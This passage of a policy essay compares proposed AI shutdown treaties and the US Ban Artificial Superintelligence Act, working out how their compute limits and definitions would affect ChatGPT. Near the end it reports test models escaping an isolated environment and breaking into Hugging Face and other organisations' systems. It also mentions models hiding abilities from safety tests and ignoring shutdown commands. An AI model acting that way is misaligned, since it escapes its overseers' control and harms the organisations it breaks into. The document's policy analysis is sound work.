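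Miotti expected dangerous systems to need less compute over time, and he provided for a conference in Geneva at least once a year to review the Moratorium Threshold. The members would also negotiate to create an international agency with the power to adjust both thresholds. The agency could lift the moratorium if it had compelling evidence that it could build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

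Lowering the limit has a different effect here than in Yudkowsky's essay. His ceiling restricts only future training, so a model trained legally stays legal when the ceiling falls. Miotti's limit also applies to use, so each reduction could force companies to withdraw existing products. If the conference lowered the Moratorium Threshold to 10^23 FLOP, for example, GPT-3 would become illegal too. A business that built its customer service on a permitted model could lose access to that model after the next annual meeting.

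The draft's definition of a FLOP could undo much of this. Miotti defines it as a "single-precision (32-bit)" operation, which uses numbers stored with 32 binary digits. Developers mostly train large models with less precise numbers because it is faster, and Aguirre gives GPT-4's compute in 16-bit operations. Read literally, Miotti's definition would exclude most of GPT-4's training from the count, so the model might be legal. He surely didn't intend this, and a revision could fix it by adding a conversion factor between the formats.

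GPT-4 might still be banned even then, because Miotti's treaty would also ban human-level AI, however much compute it used. Miotti defines this as AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of intellectual tasks and isn't confined to a narrow field. Whether GPT-4 fits this definition depends on which humans the treaty's members compare it with, and on which tasks. Aguirre wrote in the same month that GPT-4 and its rivals had "reached parity with typical humans across a wide variety of tasks", and a regulator who agreed could ban GPT-4 on this ground alone. A regulator who compared it with experts, or counted the tasks at which it failed, could allow it.

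Other draft treaties use a compute threshold to trigger supervision instead of a ban. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals made since 2023 and proposes a treaty requiring oversight of AI above a set amount of compute. GPT-4 could presumably stay in use under this treaty if the inspectors were satisfied.

### Aguirre's caps on training and running

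Aguirre, the director of the Future of Life Institute, wanted to limit how fast a model runs as well as how much compute goes into it. He argued that people can't supervise a system that works much faster than they do, and that many highly capable systems running in parallel at high speed would probably amount to a superhuman one. A cap on training prevents neither problem, because the developer can buy more chips and run the finished model faster.

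In the first version of his essay, from November 2023, Aguirre drew the line at about the level of GPT-4, which he put at around 10^25 FLOP for training and between 10^15 and 10^16 operations per second for running. GPT-4's estimated training compute is twice that figure, but Aguirre was working in powers of ten and clearly meant to keep GPT-4. He devoted a good part of the essay to the benefits people could still get from systems of its generation, and quoted the economist Michael Webb's view that they could power 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth".

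The running limit would probably have been tolerable too. According to the leaked figures Aguirre used, GPT-4 needs 5.6 × 10^14 operations for each token it writes. At 10^16 operations per second, it could write about 18 tokens a second, two or three times the seven that Aguirre estimated it would need to keep up with human thought. Someone reading the reply as it appeared would hardly notice the cap. A program that used GPT-4 to process thousands of pages would take much longer.

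Aguirre's latest version, from March 2025, proposes hard limits of 10^27 FLOP on the total compute behind any output and 10^20 FLOP per second on the rate of running. These caps are a hundred times higher for training and at least ten thousand times higher for running than those in the first version. He noted that 10^27 was more than any existing model had used. In 2023 he wanted the caps to prevent AI that outperforms people across the board, but in 2025 he wrote that a compute limit probably couldn't do this unless it was quite low. The 2025 caps are meant to stop superintelligence, and he leaves slightly weaker systems to liability law and safety standards.

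Training GPT-4 took about 2% of the compute the new cap allows, so the model could stay in use. Aguirre wants a report on every model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second, so OpenAI would have to report GPT-4's compute, which would settle how much it took.

The caps apply to existing models as well as new ones. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, the technical supplement to the 2025 version, include a table of risk tiers that prohibits training or deploying any model that exceeds either cap. Like Miotti's ban, this one covers use, but its limit is a thousand times higher. Below the caps, the requirements depend on whether a system is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre lists GPT-4 as strong only in generality, so it would need no approval for training. Its deployment rules would depend on risk and use, and might include a safety case, which is a documented argument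 that the product is safe enough. Today's flagship models, which can carry out long tasks on their own, would probably face much stricter conditions.

Aguirre's method of counting also covers distillation. If a developer trains a small model on a large model's answers, the large model's training compute counts towards the small model's total, which would therefore be higher than the large model's own. The same rule applies to any AI-generated training data that a human has not significantly changed. This is sensible in principle but would be hard to audit, because the web now contains a lot of chatbot text and no developer can trace every page to the model that wrote it.

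The running cap needs a clearer definition before anyone could apply it to ChatGPT. At the end of 2025 OpenAI used chips equivalent to about 850,000 H100s for inference. At 10^15 operations a second each, they have a combined top speed of 8.5 × 10^20, over eight times the cap. But Aguirre's definition counts only computations that could have affected a given output, and one user's conversation normally has no effect on another's, so an ordinary chat is far below the limit. However, Keep the Future Human suggests using the speed of the whole cluster that runs the model as a shortcut. If OpenAI served a single model from a cluster of more than 100,000 H100s, the shortcut could put the model over the cap even though no single reply came close to it.

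Enforcement would also differ from Yudkowsky's proposal to close the clusters. Aguirre wants AI chips to have built-in locks, so that a large cluster needs regular permission from a remote authority to keep computing. The authority could license a model for a limited amount of use at a time and turn it off by refusing to renew the licence. OpenAI could then keep running GPT-4 on chips that no longer had permission to run a larger model.

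## The 2025 MIRI draft agreement: new training banned, existing chatbots kept

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 would let existing versions of ChatGPT keep running, a point that Yudkowsky's essay in TIME left unclear. Its notes on chip inspections list running "(extant versions of) ChatGPT" among the legitimate uses of AI chips. At more than fifty pages, with fifteen articles and a commentary on most of them, the full report is the most detailed text of a shutdown regime so far. A 16-page version appeared in July 2026 in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference, a meeting on safe and ethical AI.

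The United States and China would lead the coalition as the first two members of its Executive Council, each with a veto. Under them, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips, inspect training runs and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency, its director could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

### The limits

The agreement would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to report it in advance, show inspectors the code and data, get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and use only techniques on an approved list. Anyone could train below 10^22 FLOP without approval. Post-training would have a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP, which would also apply to any further training of a model that existed before the agreement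 took effect.

GPT-3 would fall in the band that needs approval. The band's upper limit is only about three times GPT-3's training compute, and between 50 and 100 models had already passed it by mid-2025. MIRI set the limit slightly below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, which it considered near the state of the art. It would have preferred to limit capabilities, but developers can't measure those before training. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* also starts from the fact that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs. The resulting limit is a hundredth of the level at which several US laws begin to apply.

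The agreement also avoids the problem with number formats in Miotti's treaty. Developers must count total operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so using less precise numbers doesn't reduce the count.

The chip limit supports the training limits. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored site within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Running at half their top speed for 8-bit arithmetic, they would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with a small private cluster could therefore train a small model unobserved, but would need years to train a prohibited one. A lower chip limit would be safer but much harder to enforce, because MIRI expects clusters of fewer than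 about 100 chips to be quite difficult to find.

### What the agreement treats as superintelligence

The agreement defines superintelligence as AI with such superhuman cognitive performance that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". As far as anyone knows, no current chatbot meets this definition. But inspectors could not use the definition to assess a system, because the only conclusive proof that a system meets it would be a catastrophe caused by that system.

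Under the draft agreement, the coalition therefore presumes that any developer who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. A company that used 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train a better customer-service bot couldn't defend itself by showing that this was all it wanted. The presumption matters because the agreement permits sanctions against attempts to build superintelligence and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes on the facilities. It is harsh, but without it inspectors would have to prove what a developer intended.

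The Technical Body could make exceptions for narrow uses, authorising training for self-driving vehicles, medical technology, safety evaluations and other activities that its director considers safe, even above 10^24 FLOP. Either member of the Council could veto an exception. In principle "other activities" could include a chatbot, but a successor to ChatGPT would be a more capable general-purpose model, which the agreement is meant to prevent. The paper also acknowledges that its definition of AI may be too broad and needs refining to exclude things like spellcheckers.

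### The version on the book's website

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, argues for an international ban on superintelligence. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, is closely related to the MIRI draft agreement. The two texts set the same numerical limits but differ in their institutions and some of their rules.

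| | November 2025 agreement | Version on the book's website |
|---|---|---|
| New training | banned above 10^24 FLOP | same |
| Further training of existing models | banned above 10^23 FLOP | same |
| Largest unmonitored cluster | 16 H100-equivalents | same |
| Governing council | US and China at first, each with a veto | 15 members, mostly deciding by majority |
| Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | need written approval | 30 days of silence count as approval, unless the agency asks for more time |
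| Exceptions for narrow uses | Technical Body decides, Council can veto | two-thirds of the council must agree |
| Restricted AI research | work that significantly advances general-purpose AI towards superintelligence or greatly cuts the compute needed | any improvement in the capabilities of frontier models, or in the efficiency of their development or use |

The broader research restriction in the website's version could affect ChatGPT's price. If an OpenAI engineer found a way to train models to answer questions with half as many chips, that work would be restricted because it makes AI more efficient to use. The November agreement is less clear. Its article on research has a narrower definition, but the accompanying notes would ban improvements to the algorithms for training or running models if they make the models more capable.

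The book sets a lower chip limit, equivalent to eight H100s. A footnote to If Anyone Builds It's *Article II* explains that 16 H100s is twice the amount the book calls clearly safe, and describes the higher number as "likely still safe for some time yet". Scher's August 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, also used eight, and the November paper mentions a possible later reduction to eight. The difference doesn't affect ChatGPT, which runs on far more chips than either number, but it would matter to a small company that runs an open-weight model on a dozen H100s of its own.

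### ChatGPT on the day the agreement takes effect

If the draft agreement took effect, ChatGPT could keep running on its current model, because no article orders OpenAI to withdraw a finished model. OpenAI would have to stop any training run already above 10^24 FLOP. It could apparently still release a model that it had finished training but not yet launched, because the limits apply to training.

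Over the next 120 days, OpenAI's cloud suppliers would declare their chips to the Technical Body. Large data centres could stay where they are and in private hands, while owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely. Inspections would then begin, and these pose the greatest risk of interrupting ChatGPT. If the Technical Body can't be sure what a group of chips is doing, the operator would have to switch them off, even if they have only ever answered questions. MIRI thinks current technology for remote monitoring has too many security holes, so at first chips would probably have to be inspected on site or switched off. With so many chips to check, a shortage of inspectors could cause unintended outages.

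One way to check the chips is to slow the connections between them. In Scher's example, a training run is divided among groups of 64 chips. Each group processes its own portion of the data, but the groups have to exchange large amounts of results after every step. Groups answering users' questions hardly need to communicate, so with slow cables between groups, ChatGPT would work normally but a large training run would become very inefficient. Scher warned that the method might stop working if developers got better at training across slow connections.

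Inspectors could also rerun a sample of an operator's declared work to check whether the results match. For ChatGPT, this would presumably mean rerunning some users' conversations. The authors want inspectors to see only what they need and mention the risk to users' data, but leave the details to later research.

OpenAI could still update its models a little, but it would need approval for any update above 10^22 FLOP. The limit of 10^23 FLOP is about half a percent of GPT-4's estimated training compute, and 10,000 H100s running at half speed with 8-bit numbers would use it up in less than three hours. By the formula for training compute, the limit allows about 170 billion tokens of extra training for a model with 100 billion active parameters, or 100 billion tokens if OpenAI uses reinforcement learning. For a model with a trillion active parameters, both numbers are ten times smaller. This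 is probably enough to correct factual errors, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol, or to teach the model about recent events.

The definitions don't make clear whether the compute used in successive updates is counted together. A hundred updates of just under 10^22 FLOP would each need no approval, but together they would use nearly 10^24 FLOP, ten times the limit for a single post-training run. The Technical Body would probably treat such a series as one run, but the agreement should make this explicit.

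OpenAI could train new models with up to 10^24 FLOP if inspectors approved, but that limit would rule out a true successor to its existing ones. A new model trained with as much compute as GPT-4 would use about 21 times the limit, one on the scale of Grok 4 about 500 times, and even another DeepSeek-R1 four times. With 10,000 H100s, OpenAI would reach the limit in a little over a day. It might also train a small model on the answers of its existing large one, a technique called distillation. Aguirre's rules would count the large model's compute towards the total, but the MIRI definition would leave it out because it covers only the computation that adjusts a model's parameters. OpenAI's ability to use this loophole would depend on whether the Technical Body put distillation on its list of approved techniques.

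OpenAI could also keep improving the product around the model. The definition of frontier methods excludes anything that does not change the model's parameters, such as prompting, so OpenAI could rewrite its standing instructions to the model or connect it to more services. Scher imagined OpenAI announcing that it would do no more frontier training and was "only going to work on product", with outside auditors on site to verify this. Much of the computing capacity that OpenAI now uses for research and training would become idle, and if inspectors agreed, the company could use it to give ChatGPT's users faster replies or a larger number of replies.

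People in countries outside the agreement could keep using ChatGPT at first, because it would run on monitored chips in member countries. The MIRI paper suggests that the coalition could later cut off non-members' access to models to put more pressure on them.

### Why existing models stay

The main reason for allowing existing chatbots is that they are judged to pose too little risk to ban. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), written by one of the draft's four authors, explains that a regime like the draft's would permit inference on existing systems because these are "not catastrophically dangerous". If that is right, users would lose a lot if ChatGPT were switched off, and it would do little to prevent extinction.

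Allowing existing models to stay in use also makes the agreement easier to enforce. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so inspectors looking for training can concentrate on large sites, while a ban on use would require them to look for much smaller ones. It is also easier to find out whether somebody is creating a new model than what people are using an existing one to do.

The MIRI paper says it isn't feasible to stop people from using open-weight models whose parameters are already public, though it is feasible to prevent large modifications to them. Use is hard to stop because the agreement leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and 16 H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory between them. Barnett puts the size of the leading open-weight models at around one terabyte, so a model of that size would just about fit.

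There are also political reasons to spare existing chatbots. Barnett worries that people and businesses will come to depend on AI and resist any restraint, so he recommends letting them keep what they have, which would demand less of them. Governments would have a reason to join because members could use AI under supervision, keep their chips and buy new ones, while sales to non-members would normally be refused. These are good reasons for sparing ChatGPT, but they don't show that it is safe, and the draft agreement doesn't treat the exemption as permanent.

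### When running a model becomes dangerous

The MIRI draft agreement allows existing chatbots to keep running only if nobody has trained a dangerous model. Governments would have to control inference as well as training once somebody had trained a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, or one that could do a substantial part of AI research by itself. The second kind could invent more efficient methods and so make up for the limits on hardware. In his 2025 talk, Scher said that allowing inference worked for a world in which nobody had trained a dangerous model "to my knowledge", and that the line would have to be in a different place if somebody had.

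Barnett's broad definition of "catastrophically dangerous" covers models that can directly cause catastrophic harm, models that can substantially help to develop such systems, and any model that somebody could modify to do either. A chatbot could therefore qualify because of what it might be able to do after further training, even if nothing it does today is particularly alarming.

He describes two ways to control inference. Inspectors could look for prohibited tasks, such as designing biological weapons or doing AI research, or check that chips run only approved models. Governments would also have to find and monitor every small cluster capable of running the dangerous model. If OpenAI's newest model weren't on the approved list, ChatGPT could stay online with an older or weaker one. ChatGPT might keep the newest model if inspectors looked only for prohibited tasks, but someone would have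 to monitor what users asked. Since the present limits cover training and chips, either system would probably require an amendment, which every member of the Council would have to approve.

Barnett argues that deleting the dangerous model wouldn't solve the problem, because training a frontier model creates many copies. The work is spread over many chips, and the developer regularly saves the unfinished model. Somebody could have stolen a copy before the monitoring began, or the developer could have hidden one. Even if a country deleted every copy, it might be unable to prove this to a rival. This is the strongest argument for stopping before such a model exists, and it means ordering OpenAI to delete a model would give other governments little assurance that it was gone.

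Judging by their public statements from 2026, the authors don't think current models have reached this point. Barnett wrote that existing systems were not catastrophically dangerous, and MIRI repeated the limits unchanged in its May 2026 summary. As of 9 September 2026, no title or summary on the blog of MIRI's technical governance team announced a change of mind. But Barnett also wrote that models "could soon be catastrophically dangerous" and that companies were racing to automate AI research. In the original report, the authors had written only that, as of August 2025, existing models didn't "obviously" seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence substantially.

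Barnett made his assessment before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI rated that model "Critical" for cybersecurity, but the rating doesn't establish whether the model meets Barnett's definition. A government that believed it did could accept MIRI's whole argument and still conclude that today's ChatGPT needs controls. Barnett writes that nobody knows how to measure whether a model could set off catastrophic AI development on its own, so his reassurance about current models is hard to verify.

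### Objections and replies

Scher and colleagues argue that governments shouldn't wait until the danger is clearer, because nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce a dangerous model, and stopping after one exists would require much more invasive controls on inference. Scher compared the situation to driving towards a cliff in fog. An early agreement might therefore be gentler on ChatGPT's users, because it could let them keep their chatbot.

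The ban on research is probably the most controversial part. The drafters agree that such bans are normally a bad idea, but they think a limit on compute alone would fail, because developers need less compute each year to reach the same ability. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required compute by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Enforcement is a weaker point, as Scher conceded in his talk. A small team with a few computers is much harder to find than a data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher et al., 2026), a later paper by MIRI researchers, lists 28 possible mechanisms for verifying a research ban, but the list doesn't establish that any combination of them would work against a determined state.

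Other critics fear that tracking chips and interviewing researchers would help authoritarian governments. The authors accept that governments could abuse these powers, but answer that superintelligence would concentrate far more power, perhaps in the hands of one to ten people. They propose safeguards such as narrow legal authority and joint control by several countries. Their reply is persuasive only to readers who already think superintelligence is likely to arrive soon. Those who doubt this would see new surveillance in exchange for protection from a remote danger.

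Another objection is that the agreement is too permissive. A country could break it and quickly start training on the chips that now run ChatGPT. If governments instead destroyed those chips and the factories that make them, a country that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild. MIRI acknowledges that it is giving up some safety to keep the benefits of existing AI, and it relies on inspections and the threat of enforcement to make up the difference. It also acknowledges that a training limit doesn't cover the abilities a reasoning model may gain after training by computing for longer on each question.

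Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), of the Existential Risk Observatory, examine proposed AI agreements in *How to Catch a GPU*. They argue that an agreement has to control every place with enough capacity to violate it, which means stopping people from acquiring chips outside the system, finding the chips already outside it, and preventing the removal of those inside. If dangerous capabilities come to require less compute, more people will have enough chips to break the rules, and all three tasks will become harder. To address the same problem, the MIRI draft restricts research and allows the Technical Body to lower the limits.

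The MIRI paper acknowledges that no government is about to sign the agreement, and proposes starting with smaller steps. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and would begin tracking chips within their borders. Later they would notify each other of large training runs and test inspection methods, before negotiating binding limits. None of the early steps would change anything for ChatGPT's users. The delay would still matter to them, because companies would keep training stronger models in the meantime, and the exemption for existing models depends on none of those newer models being dangerous to run.

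## The US bill to ban superintelligence and what it would do to ChatGPT

No government has adopted the MIRI draft, but two members of the US Congress have proposed a bill to ban superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it three weeks later. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

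The bill would temporarily pause advanced AI based on training compute and permanently ban superintelligence based on what a system can do. ChatGPT could keep its current models during the pause. It is less certain whether the ban would cover ChatGPT, because the sponsors described the banned systems differently at the beginning and end of September.

### What the pause would freeze

The House bill generally counts a system as advanced if its training took at least 10^25 "integer or floating-point operations", according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. EU law imposes extra duties on developers at the same threshold, and several US state laws start at 10^26. The secretary of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the bill's threshold every year.

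Counting integer operations closes a gap in Miotti's treaty, which counted only 32-bit floating-point operations. A developer couldn't get under the US bill's threshold by training with whole numbers or less precise numbers.

During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that wasn't yet on the market. The Standard's account mentions no duty to withdraw a system already in use. If the pause had begun on 23 September, the day Sanders introduced the bill, ChatGPT's subscribers would have kept GPT-6 Astra. Assuming GPT-6.2 Astra exceeds the threshold, OpenAI could not have launched it in November, whether it was a new model or a further-trained version of GPT-6 Astra.

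GPT-6 Astra almost certainly exceeds the threshold, though OpenAI hasn't published its training compute. If OpenAI trained it on 100,000 Blackwell chips running at 40% of their top speed, the run would have passed 10^25 operations in about 28 hours. Grok 4 is also far above the threshold by Epoch AI's estimate, while DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B are at roughly half the threshold or less.

GPT-5.6 Luna, the default on ChatGPT's free plan before the GPT-6.2 launch, is much harder to assess because there is no compute figure for it. If a cheap model like Luna took fewer than 10^25 operations to train, OpenAI could keep improving it during the pause while the paid models stayed frozen. OpenAI could also train new models below that threshold. A model with 100 billion active parameters could train on about 17 trillion tokens before reaching it, according to the formula for training compute. The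 free version of ChatGPT might therefore slowly catch up with the paid one.

### A chatbot that nobody may update

The American bill's threshold for new models is ten times the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, but the bill is stricter about existing models above the threshold. The MIRI draft would allow limited further training of a finished model, whereas the bill's pause would allow no fine-tuning of a covered model. If GPT-5.6 Sol is above the threshold, OpenAI could not have made its August 2026 correction to the model under the pause.

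This could make ChatGPT less safe in some cases. Suppose a user discovers a prompt that gets a covered model to explain how to make a nerve agent. OpenAI would normally train the model to refuse, but the pause would forbid this unless the bill makes an exception for safety repairs. The company could still screen messages with a separate, smaller model, or take the product offline until the new department could help.

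The word "modified" also needs a definition. If it refers only to the model's parameters, OpenAI could keep changing the rest of the product, for example by rewriting its standing instructions or connecting it to a calendar. If it refers to the whole system, even a new button might count. The first reading seems more natural, because the threshold concerns training. Under that reading, ChatGPT could also look up recent news on the web, so its answers wouldn't become outdated as quickly as its parameters.

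The pause has no fixed end date. According to The Standard, it would last until the department was fully staffed and had set the required safety rules. The sponsors say "up and running" in their summaries, which is easier to achieve. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002, and it took over most of its component agencies the following March, but those agencies already had employees. A Department of Artificial Intelligence would have to recruit many of its specialists from the companies it would regulate. If the law required full staffing, a president who opposed it could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, but that would hurt the companies he wanted to help.

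After the pause, developers would have to submit plans before building an advanced system and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that companies would need authorisation to "develop or distribute" qualifying models. OpenAI arguably distributes a model for as long as it sells access to it, so it might need authorisation even for models that had stayed online during the pause. That could make the end of the pause riskier for ChatGPT than the pause itself.

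### How the definition of superintelligence changed

The summary of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act that Sanders and Casar issued on 3 September defines superintelligence as an AI system whose abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in "a broad range of domains or tasks". The definition also covers systems that "can easily be modified" to reach that level, and systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

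The sponsors were using narrower language by the time they introduced the bill. Their press release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence as an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance" in most domains, or one that could destroy or disempower humanity. This definition matches The Standard's account of the House bill, so it is probably closer to what the sponsors introduced than the earlier language.

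Journalists blurred the difference. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* said that the bill would prohibit systems that "surpass human intelligence", then repeated the summary's "match or exceed" in the next sentence. An Associated Press report, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), used "exceeds human cognitive ability" and didn't mention how many domains this had to cover.

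| Source | Level compared with people | Breadth | Systems that are easy to modify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors' summary, 3 September | match or exceed | a broad range of domains or tasks | included |
| Sponsors' press release, 23 September | exceed | most domains | not mentioned |
| The Standard, on the House bill | surpass | most fields | not mentioned |
| Los Angeles Times | exceed | not stated | not mentioned |

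"Surpass" and "exceed" mean the same thing, so the important difference is whether a system that only equals people is legal. Breadth also matters, because ten tasks could be a broad range and still fall far short of most of what people do with their minds.

### Could a chatbot of late 2026 qualify?

The wording of 3 September could cover ChatGPT. Aguirre judged in 2023 that GPT-4 matched typical people on many tasks, which is very close to the sponsors' phrase. If he was right, the summary's definition covers GPT-4, which OpenAI has since retired as obsolete, and every stronger model that people use today.

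OpenAI made a similar claim about GPT-6 Astra on the day the sponsors published their summary. Its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios. Roll Call describes artificial general intelligence as AI that could equal human reasoning, and says superintelligence generally means something beyond that. A system that equals human reasoning would seem to "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Brockman was promoting a product, and no regulator would have to accept his description, but OpenAI would have found it awkward to argue the opposite in court.

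The wording of 23 September gives OpenAI a much better defence. A system has to do better than people in most domains, so somebody has to decide which people to compare it with and what counts as a domain. Current flagship models easily beat a typical adult at translation, programming and questions about medicine or law. It is less clear that they would do better at running a small shop for a year or noticing that a colleague is upset. Whether a regulator finds GPT-6.2 Astra superintelligent could therefore depend on whether its list of domains consists mainly of academic subjects or everyday jobs.

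If the comparison is with specialists, today's chatbots probably don't qualify, because they may match good specialists in a few fields but not in most domains. GPT-6 Astra's "Critical" rating for cybersecurity suggests that it is one of those fields. The specialist reading also best fits the word "superintelligence" and Casar's assurance, reported by Roll Call, that the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems. A court would probably prefer it to a reading that outlawed products with a billion users.

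The phrase about systems that can "easily be modified" would weaken this defence if it remains anywhere in the bill. Developers train chatbots to refuse some requests, and further training can undo this. A regulator might therefore have to assess the model with those refusals removed and with any tools that someone could quickly add. The summary doesn't say how much time or money a modification could take and still count as easy.

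The alternative test, whether a system could destroy or disempower humanity, resembles the MIRI draft's definition and is just as hard to apply before a catastrophe. The sponsors' summaries don't mention a presumption like MIRI's against developers who break the training limits, so prosecutors would probably have to prove what a system could do. The 3 September version also covered disempowerment through "undermining" the US government, which a hostile official could stretch to include a chatbot that writes effective propaganda. The later press release mentions only overthrowing the government.

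### Superintelligence precursors

The bill's restrictions on "superintelligence precursor characteristics" are a more immediate threat to ChatGPT. According to Roll Call, Casar described them as a ban on systems that show certain abilities. Roll Call lists the ability to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. The press release adds the ability to develop new AI in place of people. A system could have any of these abilities without exceeding humans in most domains.

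Read literally, a ban on the capacity to deceive would cover almost any chatbot. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 reported that readers could tell the model's short news articles from real ones only about 52% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Later models can write convincing fakes too. The sponsors presumably meant an AI that misleads the people in charge of it, for example by hiding its abilities during a safety test. A workable rule would have to specify that kind of deception.

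Self-modification has the same problem. A chatbot that saves notes about a user's preferences changes its later behaviour, so it loosely modifies its own functions. Few people would call this a step towards superintelligence. A system that rewrites its own training code and starts a new training run would be much more worrying, and a good definition would separate the two.

For weapons, a lot depends on whether the regulator tests the model or the product. A model may contain enough knowledge to help a chemist build a weapon even if the chatbot refuses to discuss it. If refusals count, OpenAI could comply by improving its safeguards. If they don't, the company would have to remove the knowledge from the model, which is difficult because the same chemistry is useful for making medicines.

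The sponsors seem to expect repairs in at least some cases. Under their plan, the department would supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities", such as the ability to ignore shutdown commands or carry out unauthorised cyberattacks. Removing a capability normally requires further training, which the pause forbids for advanced systems. An order from the department would presumably override the pause, but the department might not exist yet when OpenAI discovered the problem.

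The sponsors had recent examples in mind. MeriTalk reports that OpenAI disclosed in late July 2026 that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face. OpenAI later acknowledged that the system had also accessed four other publicly available services. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests, and Meta admitted a similar incident. Although these incidents happened in testing and the chatbots people use have extra safeguards, the incidents make it hard for the companies to argue that nothing they have built shows the abilities the bill lists.

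### Disconnection, destruction and dissolution

The department could order a company to disconnect a potentially dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative, according to Tom's Guide. For ChatGPT, disconnection could mean cutting off the model's access to websites, so users would lose web search but could still chat. It could also mean cutting the connection between the model and its users, which would close the service.

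An order to make one model inoperative would disrupt users less, because OpenAI could move them to another model, as it does when it retires one. If the department decided that a model was superintelligent, it would supervise the model's destruction, and the ban would also forbid anyone to acquire or distribute it. The same definition would presumably cover every model of similar ability, so OpenAI would have to go back to a weaker one.

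The penalties could end ChatGPT even if a legal model were available. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as legal action forcing a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. Tom's Guide reports that the government could also seize intellectual property and other assets connected to a violation. If a court dissolved OpenAI over one illegal training run, ChatGPT would need a new owner, who might not be able to buy the seized models.

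People could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The Standard reports that this would apply to individuals who recklessly breach certain provisions, and that others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. According to Tom's Guide, the prison terms could apply to company decision-makers and to people with no connection to a company. That might include somebody who downloaded an open-weight model above the threshold and fine-tuned it at home, though it isn't clear that doing so would breach a provision that carries a prison term.

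Such heavy penalties make the vague definitions a legal problem as well as a practical one. American courts can strike down a criminal law if people can't tell clearly enough what it forbids. The 10^25 threshold is easily clear enough, because a developer can calculate the compute before a run starts, but "exceeds human cognitive performance" might not be. The sponsors could fix this by letting the department publish a list of tests and scores, so that developers know in advance which results would make a model illegal.

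### What would apply outside the United States

The Act could affect people everywhere who use American chatbots. OpenAI serves users abroad with models it trains in the United States, so a pause there would also delay ChatGPT's next upgrade in countries such as Brazil. The Act would not be a worldwide shutdown, however, so DeepSeek could continue training in China.

The bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use tools such as export controls to prevent its development worldwide. The new department would work with the State Department on the agreements. As the sponsors describe them, the agreements would cover only the ban, while the pause at 10^25 operations would apply only in the US. If other countries copied only the ban, ChatGPT's future would depend entirely on how they defined superintelligence, because they would have no compute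 limit to apply.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, also gives no numerical limit and no procedure for deciding which systems count as superintelligence. Its introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The statement calls for a prohibition on developing it until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

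That is a far higher bar than either of the American definitions. A chatbot that beat most people at most things would still be legal if a good historian or dispatcher could outdo it at their own work. No current chatbot comes close to beating everyone at essentially everything, so ChatGPT would stay legal, and OpenAI could keep improving it. But the statement doesn't specify when OpenAI would have to stop. A company could train one stronger model after another and honestly believe each time that the new model was still below the bar. Sanders and Casar's pause deals with this by stopping all the largest training runs until there are rules, but it would also stop many that would have been harmless.

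In March 2026, Sanders also introduced a bill that would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes legislation to protect the public from AI's dangers (U.S. Senate, 2026). ChatGPT could keep running in existing data centres, but OpenAI would find it harder to add users or offer models that need more computing, whatever those models' abilities.

### The dispute over a pause

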